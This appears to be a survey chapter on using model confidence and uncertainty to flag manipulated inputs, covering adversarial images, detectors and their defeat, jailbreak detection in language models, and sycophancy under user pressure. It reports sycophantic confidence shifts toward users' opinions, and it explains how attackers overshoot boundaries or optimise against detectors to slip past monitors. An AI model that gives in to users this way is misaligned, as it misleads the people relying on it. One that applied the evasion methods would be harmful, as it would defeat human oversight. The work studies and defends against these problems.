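Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would produce the wrong label. An attacker with that aim stops as soon as the label changes, which is at the decision boundary, where the two leading options have equal logits. Neither can then have a probability above 50%. An attacker who keeps going after the label has changed can reach a much higher confidence. The two-option classifier with 1,000 pixels shows the whole range:

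| Change per pixel | Wrong option's lead in logits | Wrong option's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.04 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 99.99% |

Before the attack, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 73%. If the attack stops just past the decision boundary, the top probability falls to about 50%, which triggers an alarm set to go off below 70%. If the same attack on the same model and image continues to 0.05, the top probability rises to 98% and the alarm doesn't go off.

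In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues ran this comparison on real networks. They measured uncertainty with dropout, classifying each image 50 times with a random part of the network switched off each time and checking how much the outputs varied. On CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised the uncertainty above that of the original image in 83.4% of cases. This fell to 4.0% when the same attack continued well past the boundary. For handwritten digits the figures were 99.2% and 60.7%, so going past the boundary helped the attacker much less.

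An alarm based on the top probability can perform even worse. Hein and colleagues compared clean test images with strongly altered ones, using ordinary classifiers trained on four image datasets. The last column of the table gives the share of altered images the alarm misses when it goes off on 5% of clean images.

| Images | Average top probability, clean | Average top probability, adversarial | AUROC of low confidence | Missed at 5% false alarms |
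|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 | 99.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 100% |
| Photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 100% |

This is nearly a pure case of inversion. On CIFAR-10, an overseer who reviewed the least confident answers first would have reached most of the manipulated images last.

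A reversed alarm, which flags answers that are too confident, would have ranked most adversarial images correctly against these particular attacks. But an attacker who knows what normal confidence looks like can stop when the wrong answer reaches that level. In the two-option example, a change of 0.04 per pixel gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, which is the average confidence for clean images on CIFAR-10.

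### Uncertainty as a detector

Feinman and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial images without knowing which attack had produced them. They measured dropout uncertainty and density, which is how closely an image resembles training images with the same label in the network's last hidden layer. Each measure compensated for some of the other's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the attack that continued past the boundary seldom raised uncertainty, but it lowered density in 98.8% of cases. A detector that combined both measures had an AUROC of 0.93 for digits, 0.86 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for house numbers, counting both clean and randomly noisy images as harmless.

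None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten proposed detectors, including these two, against attackers who did not know about the detector and attackers who did. All ten failed when attackers knew about the detector and adapted to it. Carlini and Wagner did not seriously consider using the network's ordinary confidence as a detector, remarking that an adversary can easily control it.

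Dropout uncertainty performed best, catching 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images when the attacker was unaware of it. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, a result that might have made the defence look fairly robust. They then changed the attack's objective so that the network would give the wrong label whichever parts dropout switched off, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

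The detector did force the attacker to change the image more. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times as large, though a person still couldn't see it. On digits it was nearly large enough to notice. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only defence among the ten that was "not completely broken". Density did worse, failing on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who ignored it, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with a different attack from the same family, so the result depended on the attack as well as on the measure.

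Hiding the details of the network gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained a second digit network on different data, designed their attack against it, and fooled the first network 90% of the time. A somewhat larger change to the images raised this to 98%.

### Training a network to doubt altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data and teaches the network their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, their digit network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%, so many of them would be hard for a confidence-based alarm to catch.

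Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed what the network learns about altered images. They train it to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that an alarm can reject what it can no longer classify reliably. Let *d* be the largest change to any pixel and ε the largest change used in training. The network learns to give the correct one of *K* options a probability of

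λ + (1 − λ)/*K*, where λ = (1 − *d*/ε)¹⁰,

and to divide the rest equally among the others. For a clean image λ is 1, and the target is full confidence. With ten options, a change one tenth of the maximum reduces the target to 0.41. At half the maximum it is barely above 0.1, which is no better than guessing. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to extend this low confidence to larger changes and unfamiliar attacks, which ordinary adversarial training handles badly.

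They set the alarm to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, then attacked the system with seven methods, most of which were designed to maximise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Their error rate counts only images that can get past the alarm after some permitted change.

| Images and size of change | Normal training | Ordinary adversarial training | Training for low confidence |
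|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, as in training | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Digits, larger | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| House numbers, as in training | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers, larger | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, as in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |

In the first column, an attacker who maximises confidence almost always gets past a confidence alarm on an ordinary classifier. Training for low confidence helps a great deal on digits and somewhat on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, it does slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against familiar changes and almost always fails against larger ones. It does better when the attacker's limit is on the overall size of the change instead of on each pixel, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Allowing the alarm to reject 5% of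 correctly classified clean images improved the results only slightly.

The measured error rate also depends on how many attacks the testers try. On images of house numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image across 84 attempts raised it to 39.1%, so a test with only one attack would have made the defence look much safer than it was.

Hein and colleagues took a related approach and trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence in adversarial images from 1.000 to 0.633. The AUROC rose from 0.034 to 0.51, which means the networks were no longer usually more confident in adversarial images than in real ones, but an alarm based on confidence was still only about as good as guessing. The training worked better on images of house numbers,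 where the AUROC reached 0.78.

### Changing the confidence and leaving the answer alone

An attacker can also defeat an alarm without causing any errors. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones, without changing any of the answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a network called EfficientNetB0 was right 77.67% of the time both before and after the attack. But when the attacker had full access to the network and changed pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost all of the network's most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

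Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the error rate among accepted answers over every possible coverage. For EfficientNetB0, this average rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. An attacker without access to the network, working from other models, could still raise it to 18.5% with the same limit on the changes. Under those same conditions, the average for ResNet50 rose from 7.0% to 43.7%.

The attack needs only small changes because it does not have to move an image across a decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv report some damage from changes as small as 0.0005, but rounding would remove changes that small from an ordinary 8-bit image file. The results at 0.005 are therefore more relevant in practice.

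More elaborate confidence measures helped to varying degrees. Averaging five copies of ResNet50 limited the error to between 18% and 28%, depending on which models the attacker used. Dropout made little difference. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate of SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which answers to withhold, from 0.67% to 8.29% on the answers it accepted.

An important limitation of the attack is that the attacker must know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply this information. Some attackers wouldn't need it. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one, regardless of which decisions are right.

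An alarm for manipulated answers won't detect this attack, because the model would have made the same errors without it. Many of those errors would otherwise have gone to a reviewer. Monitoring accuracy won't reveal the problem either, since accuracy doesn't change.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that make a model overconfident from those that make it underconfident. It calls underconfidence attacks a threat to availability, because people or software that rely on the model may start to disregard its answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that an underconfidence attacker doesn't need to know the right answers. Someone could indiscriminately raise the uncertainty for a patient's data, so that a medical system keeps classifying the data as insufficient for a diagnosis. It also describes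 a proposal by Obadinma and colleagues to attack a model's calibration, which would mislead any person or program that uses the model's confidence.

Raising a model's uncertainty may be easier than lowering it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. This gives them a built-in measure of uncertainty, entropy, which normally distinguished the digits the network was trained on from unfamiliar images. Attacks that raised entropy on digits made it nearly useless for telling the two apart. Lowering entropy on unfamiliar images was possible but harder. If this holds more widely, attackers could find it easier to flood reviewers with false alarms than to slip a confident error past them.

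### Recent image and multimodal models

The problem also affects newer models such as CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to written descriptions and can therefore use categories it was not specifically trained on. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP on 16 sets of images with three strong attacks that changed each pixel value by at most one step on the 8-bit scale. On most of the sets, accuracy and entropy both fell, so CLIP was wrong more often but less uncertain than on the clean images, as in the panda example. The paper proposes a form of adversarial training that restores some of the lost uncertainty.

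Similar errors occur in classifiers that people might use for security. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) attacked a model that separates AI-generated images from natural ones. With the largest image changes tested, a strong attack made the model label every AI-generated image as natural. The model also became overconfident in that label, which removed the low confidence that might have sent the images to a reviewer.

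In other recent experiments, attacks raised uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), an attack made a classifier mislabel an image of the kind used to find unexploded munitions. The dropout uncertainty was 2.454 after a change of 0.02 per pixel and 5.614 after a change of 0.03, well above its level on the clean image. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty also rose sharply when attacks made a facial-attribute classifier fail, and recommends using it to flag abnormal inputs during deployment.

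These results are compatible with the ones for CLIP because they concern a different measure. Standard attacks target the label that the complete network produces, so they can leave that network confident while versions of it with some parts switched off disagree. The rise in uncertainty is good evidence that dropout can detect an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it, but Carlini and Wagner had already found this on CIFAR-10 before defeating the same measure. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still warns that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

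An attacker who wants to control confidence as well as the label may have to make a larger change, and larger changes are easier to detect in other ways. *USAD* (2026) combines measures of uncertainty with a statistical test for adversarial images. Against a standard iterative attack, its detection rate was about 20% for the smallest change tested, 63% for a change twice as large and 96% for one three times as large.

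## Jailbreaks and the confidence of a model that complies

An image classifier gives a single label, so its top probability covers the whole answer. A language model that complies with a harmful request may write hundreds of tokens, each with its own top probability. A jailbreak can therefore make the model less certain how to begin its reply without affecting its confidence in the rest. None of these probabilities measures whether the request is harmful or whether the model could still recognise it as harmful.

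### How an uncertain opening can lead to a confident reply

A language model's probability for each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The probability of a whole reply is

*p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

where *w*₁ is the first token and every factor also depends on the prompt.

Suppose a jailbreak leaves "Sure" with a probability of 0.55 as the first token and "Sorry" with 0.40. If the model writes "Sure", a refusal is no longer a natural continuation, and the next 99 tokens might each have a probability of 0.95. The geometric mean over all 100 tokens is then 0.945, compared with 0.950 if the first token had also had a probability of 0.95. An alarm based on this average would almost entirely miss the uncertainty at the start.

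Safety training may explain why the rest of the reply is so confident. Refusals usually open with a stock phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", so refusal training most directly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. If it changes the probabilities of later tokens much less, a model that has begun to comply will continue much as it would with a harmless question. Some attacks exploit this. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that attackers who optimise a prompt automatically often aim only to make a short compliant opening more likely, and the model then writes the rest.

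Jailbreak detection experiments also suggest that the opening of a reply is the most informative part. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) averaged confidence over up to ten tokens. This helped with some models and attacks, but it made detection of one optimised attack much worse on all three models tested. Candogan and colleagues found that looking beyond the fifth token did not necessarily improve their detector. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment measured confidence across a complete harmful reply.

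Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the first token might be less certain. A safety-trained model may keep a high probability of refusing even when a jailbreak gets it to comply, so the opening of a refusal competes with the opening of a compliant answer. Jailbreak prompts may also be unlike the model's training data, and the attacker's text may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input.

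If competition between the two openings is the main reason for low confidence, confidence should be low only when they have nearly equal logits. Suppose "Sorry" starts with a logit 4 higher than that of "Sure", which gives it a probability of 98% if these are the only options. An attack that just succeeds might put "Sure" ahead by 0.5, with a probability of 62%. A stronger attack might put it ahead by 4, and the model would then be as confident in complying as it had been in refusing. The same overshoot made classifiers so confident about some adversarial images.

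First-token confidence is also a poor measure of whether the model will comply. If "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here" each have a probability of 0.3, the top probability is only 0.3, but the model is at least 90% likely to start by complying. A high probability for "I" doesn't show whether the next words will be "can help" or "cannot help".

### First-token confidence on six models

Chen and colleagues measured first-token confidence on six open models from 2023, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. They applied several attacks to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and compared the resulting prompts with ordinary prompts from three other collections. An AUROC above 0.5 here means jailbreak prompts tended to produce lower first-token confidence than ordinary ones.

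In the table, the number before each arrow is for first-token confidence alone, and the number after it is for the team's improved method. Of the attacks, AutoDAN produces readable prompts, GCG adds unreadable text, and Cipher encodes requests.

| Model | AutoDAN | GCG | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
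| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.30 → 0.89 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.49 → 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.82 |

Low confidence is a good sign of a jailbreak on Llama 2, but on Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN prompts produced higher confidence than ordinary prompts in about 95% of comparisons. This reversal is nearly as complete as the one for adversarial photographs.

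The direction depends on the attack as well as the model. Vicuna 13B had an AUROC of 0.90 under AdvPrompter, another attack that produces readable prompts. Guanaco 13B's AUROC instead dropped from 0.77 under AutoDAN to 0.14 under MAC, whose prompts are unreadable. An overseer who tested only one attack on either model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about another attack.

Overshoot could explain some of this. If Vicuna has a weaker tendency to refuse, an attack of the same strength would push it further past the point where it is equally likely to comply or refuse. But that wouldn't explain why AdvPrompter lowers Vicuna's confidence, unless AdvPrompter's prompts barely succeed.

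The results also depend on which prompts Chen and colleagues counted. A refused jailbreak does no harm, so an alarm should be tested on jailbreaks that work. They report keeping only successful prompts for Cipher and for attacks transferred between models, but mention no such filter for AutoDAN or GCG. But they say AdvPrompter succeeded too rarely on Llama 2 to give stable results, which suggests that they may have filtered other attacks as well. If the AutoDAN results include refusals, some of the jailbreaks detected on Llama 2 would have failed anyway, and some of Vicuna's high confidence could have come from refusals.

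### Two corrections

The improved method, Free Jailbreak Detection, makes two changes before reading the first token's probability. It is "free" because it needs no extra run of the model.

The first change is to put a short instruction before the user's prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a good assistant. This makes the model more confident in its first token on ordinary prompts. It has less effect on jailbreak prompts, and may lower confidence. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributed to Vicuna 7B's first token, and found that the instruction contributed more when the prompt was ordinary. They infer that the jailbreak text takes up most of the model's attention. The change therefore works largely by raising the confidence of ordinary replies, which gives the alarm a better baseline.

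The second change is to divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen on training data. Guo and colleagues did this to correct overconfidence, but it can also change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, one prompt gives logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives 10, 8 and 8. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second prompt's confidence falls more because it has two fairly strong alternatives instead of one. Chen and colleagues observed that jailbreak prompts tend to spread the remaining probability more evenly, so a higher temperature lowers their confidence more.

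The instruction accounted for most of the improvement. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, the AUROC was 0.16 with neither change, 0.17 with the temperature alone, 0.79 with the instruction alone and 0.80 with both. Temperature helped more against Cipher on the same model, where it alone raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.80. The table's figures for first-token confidence alone already include the temperature change. The full method sometimes lowered the AUROC, as it did for AdvPrompter on Vicuna 13B, from 0.90 to 0.72.

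The method made many errors despite its good AUROC. On Llama 2 7B under AutoDAN, it caught 93% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 13%. If 1% of prompts were jailbreaks, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. On Vicuna 7B, it missed 32% of jailbreaks and had a false alarm rate of 23%.

The team then replaced the written instruction with one learned from examples of GCG and AutoDAN. This raised the AUROC for AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B to 0.997, and for Cipher, which was not in the training examples, to 0.93. The written instruction also worked on somewhat newer models. For successful prompts that had been optimised on other models, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and about 0.95 on ChatGPT-3.5. Neither model is close to those in use now, so the numbers may not carry over.

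The method failed when the attacker had full access to Vicuna 7B and optimised against the detector, which then had an AUROC of 0.48. Attacks optimised against the detector on Llama 2 or Guanaco were much less effective on Vicuna, where the detector's AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.89. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the detection method from attackers. Secrecy protected this detector better than it protected the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, but it is little help for open models, which anyone can download and test.

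### Training a detector on the first five tokens

Candogan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, using the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five tokens (250 numbers in all). They didn't assume that jailbreaks lower confidence. A separate safety model had classified every jailbreak in their data as successful.

In a sample of 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 ordinary prompts, the jailbreaks usually produced higher entropy at the first token. The model tended to have one or two likely first tokens after an ordinary prompt and more after a jailbreak. This fits the findings for Llama 2 and shows that the effect can occur without refused prompts.

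On Llama 2 7B, the classifier caught all AutoDAN attacks and 99.75% of GCG attacks, with false alarm rates of 0.25% and zero on two sets of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 96% of AutoDAN attacks, but its false alarm rate was about 12%. Chen and colleagues had found that first-token confidence was almost completely inverted for AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna, but a trained classifier can use an inversion as easily as a drop, because it learns from examples which pattern goes with which label.

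Some providers reveal only the five most likely tokens at each position, so the team also tested the classifier using only those, over 25 positions. It caught 85% of jailbreaks on GPT-4 with a false alarm rate of 9.5%, and 91% on GPT-4o-mini with a false alarm rate of 13%.

The need for examples is a serious weakness. On Vicuna, a classifier trained only on GCG caught 98% of other GCG attacks but no AutoDAN attacks, and one trained only on AutoDAN caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks but no GCG attacks. But a classifier trained on PAIR, which uses another language model to write its prompts, caught 84% of attacks that used a related persuasion method. If all these attacks produced the same signs of low confidence, training on one should have helped more with the others.

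Unfamiliar harmless prompts also triggered false alarms. Vicuna's classifier wrongly flagged 68% of coding tasks. Adding examples from the new task collections to its training data cut the rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% without such examples.

When Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with a set affirmative phrase, false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, which shows that the classifier has not simply learned to recognise compliant openings. An instruction that the model can easily follow makes the opening more predictable, whereas a jailbreak may produce the same opening while other openings remain plausible.

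Candogan and colleagues also tested an attack on Llama 2 that had to keep the model's output probabilities close to their normal pattern. It never succeeded within 500 steps, while the ordinary version usually succeeded within 20 to 300. They suggest that complying with a harmful request may be inherently unnatural for the model, which would make it hard for an attacker to make compliance look normal. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one model. Jailbreaks that made no attempt to hide produced high confidence most often on a different model, Vicuna. Dropout also withstood a first attack on image classifiers, but a better attack later defeated it.

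### Entropy as a warning sign

Several other detectors use entropy, but they do not all measure uncertainty about the same thing. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) present a detector based on the entropy of the model's predictions. They report that it is more adaptable and uses fewer resources than traditional defences.

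*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses prompts based on jailbreak techniques to study a model's uncertainty. These prompts raised output entropy for every reasoning model and dataset tested, by an average of 12%, 48% or 65% depending on the technique. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning had concentrated the model's probabilities, and the prompts move them back towards a less concentrated distribution. This is evidence that recent models can also become less certain under such prompts. But the percentages don't show whether an alarm would go off, because an entropy of 0.10 bits that rises by 65% is still only 0.165 bits.

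*MirrorShield* (2025) measures the entropy of attention, which shows how widely the model spreads its attention over the input. It credits *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, by Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues, with showing that jailbreaks make a model's responses inconsistent. *MirrorShield* judges whether a prompt is abnormal by comparing it with a "mirror", a companion prompt that represents ideal conditions. The relative uncertainty is expected to be 1 when the prompt and its mirror match, and it is far below 1 for jailbreaks. An overseer usually never sees the input as it was before manipulation, but the mirror can stand in for that input if it is a good substitute.

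In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied entropy while the model was still processing the prompt. At each position in a prompt, a language model computes probabilities for the next token, even though the prompt already contains it. They also computed such probabilities for earlier layers, by converting those layers' activations into logits the same way the model does at its final layer. This gave them an entropy at each position, for each prompt and layer.

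Suppose the sequence for a short prompt is 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2. Its average is 3.7, whatever the order of the values. One measure of the trend is the share of steps that go down, which here is three out of four. Kendall's τ, another measure they used, compares every pair of positions. It is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here one pair rises and nine fall, so τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

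On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b, average entropy about two thirds of the way through the network separated AdvBench requests from ordinary conversations with AUROCs of 0.67, 0.89 and 0.62. Kendall's τ was more consistent, at 0.79, 0.83 and 0.81. Counting steps in one direction did best on Llama and Qwen, with an average AUROC of 0.94 over six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts, but reached only 0.76 on Gemma. Average entropy was usually weaker than the two trend measures, though it did better than τ on Qwen.

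For harmful prompts, the trend was downwards on Llama and Qwen but upwards on Gemma, so an overseer would need to establish the direction for each model. The last layer was also less informative. On Gemma, the AUROC for τ fell from 0.80 in the middle of the network to 0.46 at the end, though it barely changed on Qwen. An alarm that uses only the model's final probabilities could therefore miss a difference that was visible in earlier layers.

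This evidence about jailbreaks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests that other researchers turn into jailbreaks, and Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied with any of the prompts. They leave testing models trained to refuse to future work. When they replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC for counting steps fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful.

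### Whether the model still recognises the harm

To test whether a model can recognise harm after a jailbreak, researchers can ask it to assess its own output in a second query. Candogan and colleagues did this as a comparison for their detector. Llama 2 flagged as harmful 99% of its replies to GCG and all of its replies to AutoDAN, while Vicuna flagged only 23% and 17%.

Llama 2's result is less impressive because it also flagged 20–31% of harmless exchanges. Llama 3 was worse, flagging 31–53% of harmless exchanges but only 6% of its replies to GCG attacks. Even an accurate second assessment shows only that the model can recognise harm when asked, not that it represented the request as harmful while complying.

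Researchers can look for such a representation in the model's hidden states, the internal activations it uses to compute its output. When Candogan and colleagues trained their classifier on hidden states instead of output probabilities, false alarm rates on Vicuna fell from about 12% to 0.25% or less. Detection of PAIR rose from 79% to 91%, but detection of the persuasion attack fell from 84% to 64%. Hidden states evidently contain information about jailbreaks that the first few output probabilities do not. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) uses similar information to estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak before the model writes anything.

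Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced distinguishable hidden states in several open models, including some with no safety training. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms removed, they then skipped the layers that reacted most strongly to jailbreaks, which blocked 78% of attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

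A jailbreak may be long, oddly worded or in code, so a classifier could separate it from harmless prompts by those features alone, without detecting any representation of harm. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that a layer that separates the two kinds of prompt well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

Earlier research that Nikolenko and colleagues cite found a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal, which adversarial prompts can suppress. A jailbreak might do this by making the request seem harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse, or it might leave the harm recognisable but block the refusal that normally follows. Measuring refusal alone can't distinguish these cases.

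A better test would train a classifier on the model's hidden states for plain harmful and harmless requests, then apply it to both kinds of request with the same jailbreak wording added. If the classifier still separated them, the jailbreak wording could not explain the difference. An alarm could then use the hidden states to detect harmful requests even if the model were fully confident in every word of its reply.

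## Sycophancy and confidence under social pressure

Sycophancy might be easier to detect than a jailbreak, since a sincere user who insists on a wrong answer isn't trying to get past an alarm. But that depends on why the model gives in. A model that gives in because it was unsure might have low confidence, which an alarm could detect. But the user's insistence might also make the model surer of the user's answer, and then the alarm wouldn't go off. A model can also be unsure before the user objects and confident afterwards, and an alarm on the final answer measures only the later confidence.

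### A user's opinion as evidence

A model that becomes more confident in what a user tells it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. People often know things that the model doesn't, so their opinions are evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the user then says that the claim is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much likelier the user is to say this if the claim is true than if it is false:

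odds after = odds before × P(user says it | true) / P(user says it | false).

If the ratio is 8, the new odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and the probability is 67%. That is a reasonable response to a well-informed user. But a user who would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true has given no information, so the ratio should be 1 and the probability should stay at 20%. A model that still uses 8 will report 67% for claims that are true only 20% of the time. Nobody can detect the mistake from the score alone, because it is 67% for both users. Text that an attacker plants in a document can work as false testimony in the same way.

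The model's top probability depends on how much weight it gives the user's opinion. With the same starting odds, the results are:

| Weight given to the user's opinion | Probability that the claim is true | Model's answer | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | False | 80% |
| 4 | 50% | Undecided | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | True | 67% |
| 16 | 80% | True | 80% |
| 40 | 91% | True | 91% |

At a weight of 8, the model is less confident in its new answer than it was in its old one, so an alarm that triggers below 70% confidence would go off. At 16 it is as confident as before, and at 40 it is more confident. Adversarial images overshoot the decision boundary in the same way, but here a persistent user could cause the overshoot by accident. Saying the same thing twice adds no information, yet a model that multiplied the odds by 8 each time would reach odds of 16 to 1 for the new answer, or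 94% confidence.

The result also depends on the probability the model initially gives the user's claim. If that probability is 10%, a weight of 8 raises it only to 47%, and the model keeps its answer. If it is 20% or 40%, the same weight raises it to 67% or 84%, and the model switches. A model that updates like this is most likely to switch when it was unsure, and those are also the cases in which it ends up most confident.

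### How much of the shift is sycophancy

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion given, with the opinion of a third party known only by a common first name, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. If a model treats opinions only as evidence, its probability should shift about as much for the third party's opinion as for the user's. The paper therefore counts only the extra shift for the user as sycophancy.

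They measured changes in confidence using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that starts at 50% confidence reaches 60% after a shift of 0.4 and 76% after a shift of 1.16.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
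| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B both moved substantially towards the user's opinion, but about four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a third party's. Llama moved slightly away from a third party's opinion, so its whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

This comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's response was reasonable. The opinion of a stranger with no known expertise may deserve almost no weight, and then a shift of 0.32 is also a mistake. Atwell and colleagues also acknowledge that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

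Two training methods reduced the problem in Llama 3.2 1B but did not remove it. The first fine-tuned the model on its own probability estimates that best followed Bayes' rule. The extra shift towards a user's opinion, compared with a third party's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12, mainly because the shift towards the third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total shift towards the user's opinion fell only to 0.78, so an uninformed user could still make the model much too confident. The second method trained the model to prefer whichever of two estimates followed Bayes' rule more closely. It left a total shift of 0.70, of which 0.41 was specific to the user.

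Another approach is to keep new evidence out of the user's message. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models with prompts that conveyed the user's attitude to a claim but gave no new reason to believe it. Other models estimated how much confidence in the claim each response expressed. A score of 28 means this confidence moves 28% as far as the user's apparent belief, in log-odds. For example, if the user's apparent belief goes from 50% to 90%, the confidence expressed in the response goes from 50% to 65%.

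Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that assumed something about the claim, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. At a score of 70, the same change in the user's belief would move the response from 50% to 82%. A model that resists a user's opinion in conversation may still adopt it when carrying out a task.

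*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that models generally agreed more when the user sounded more certain, although Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the views of very certain users on debate questions. Giving confident people more weight is rational if they are right more often, but anyone can claim to be certain, whether or not they are right.

### Doubt before the user objects

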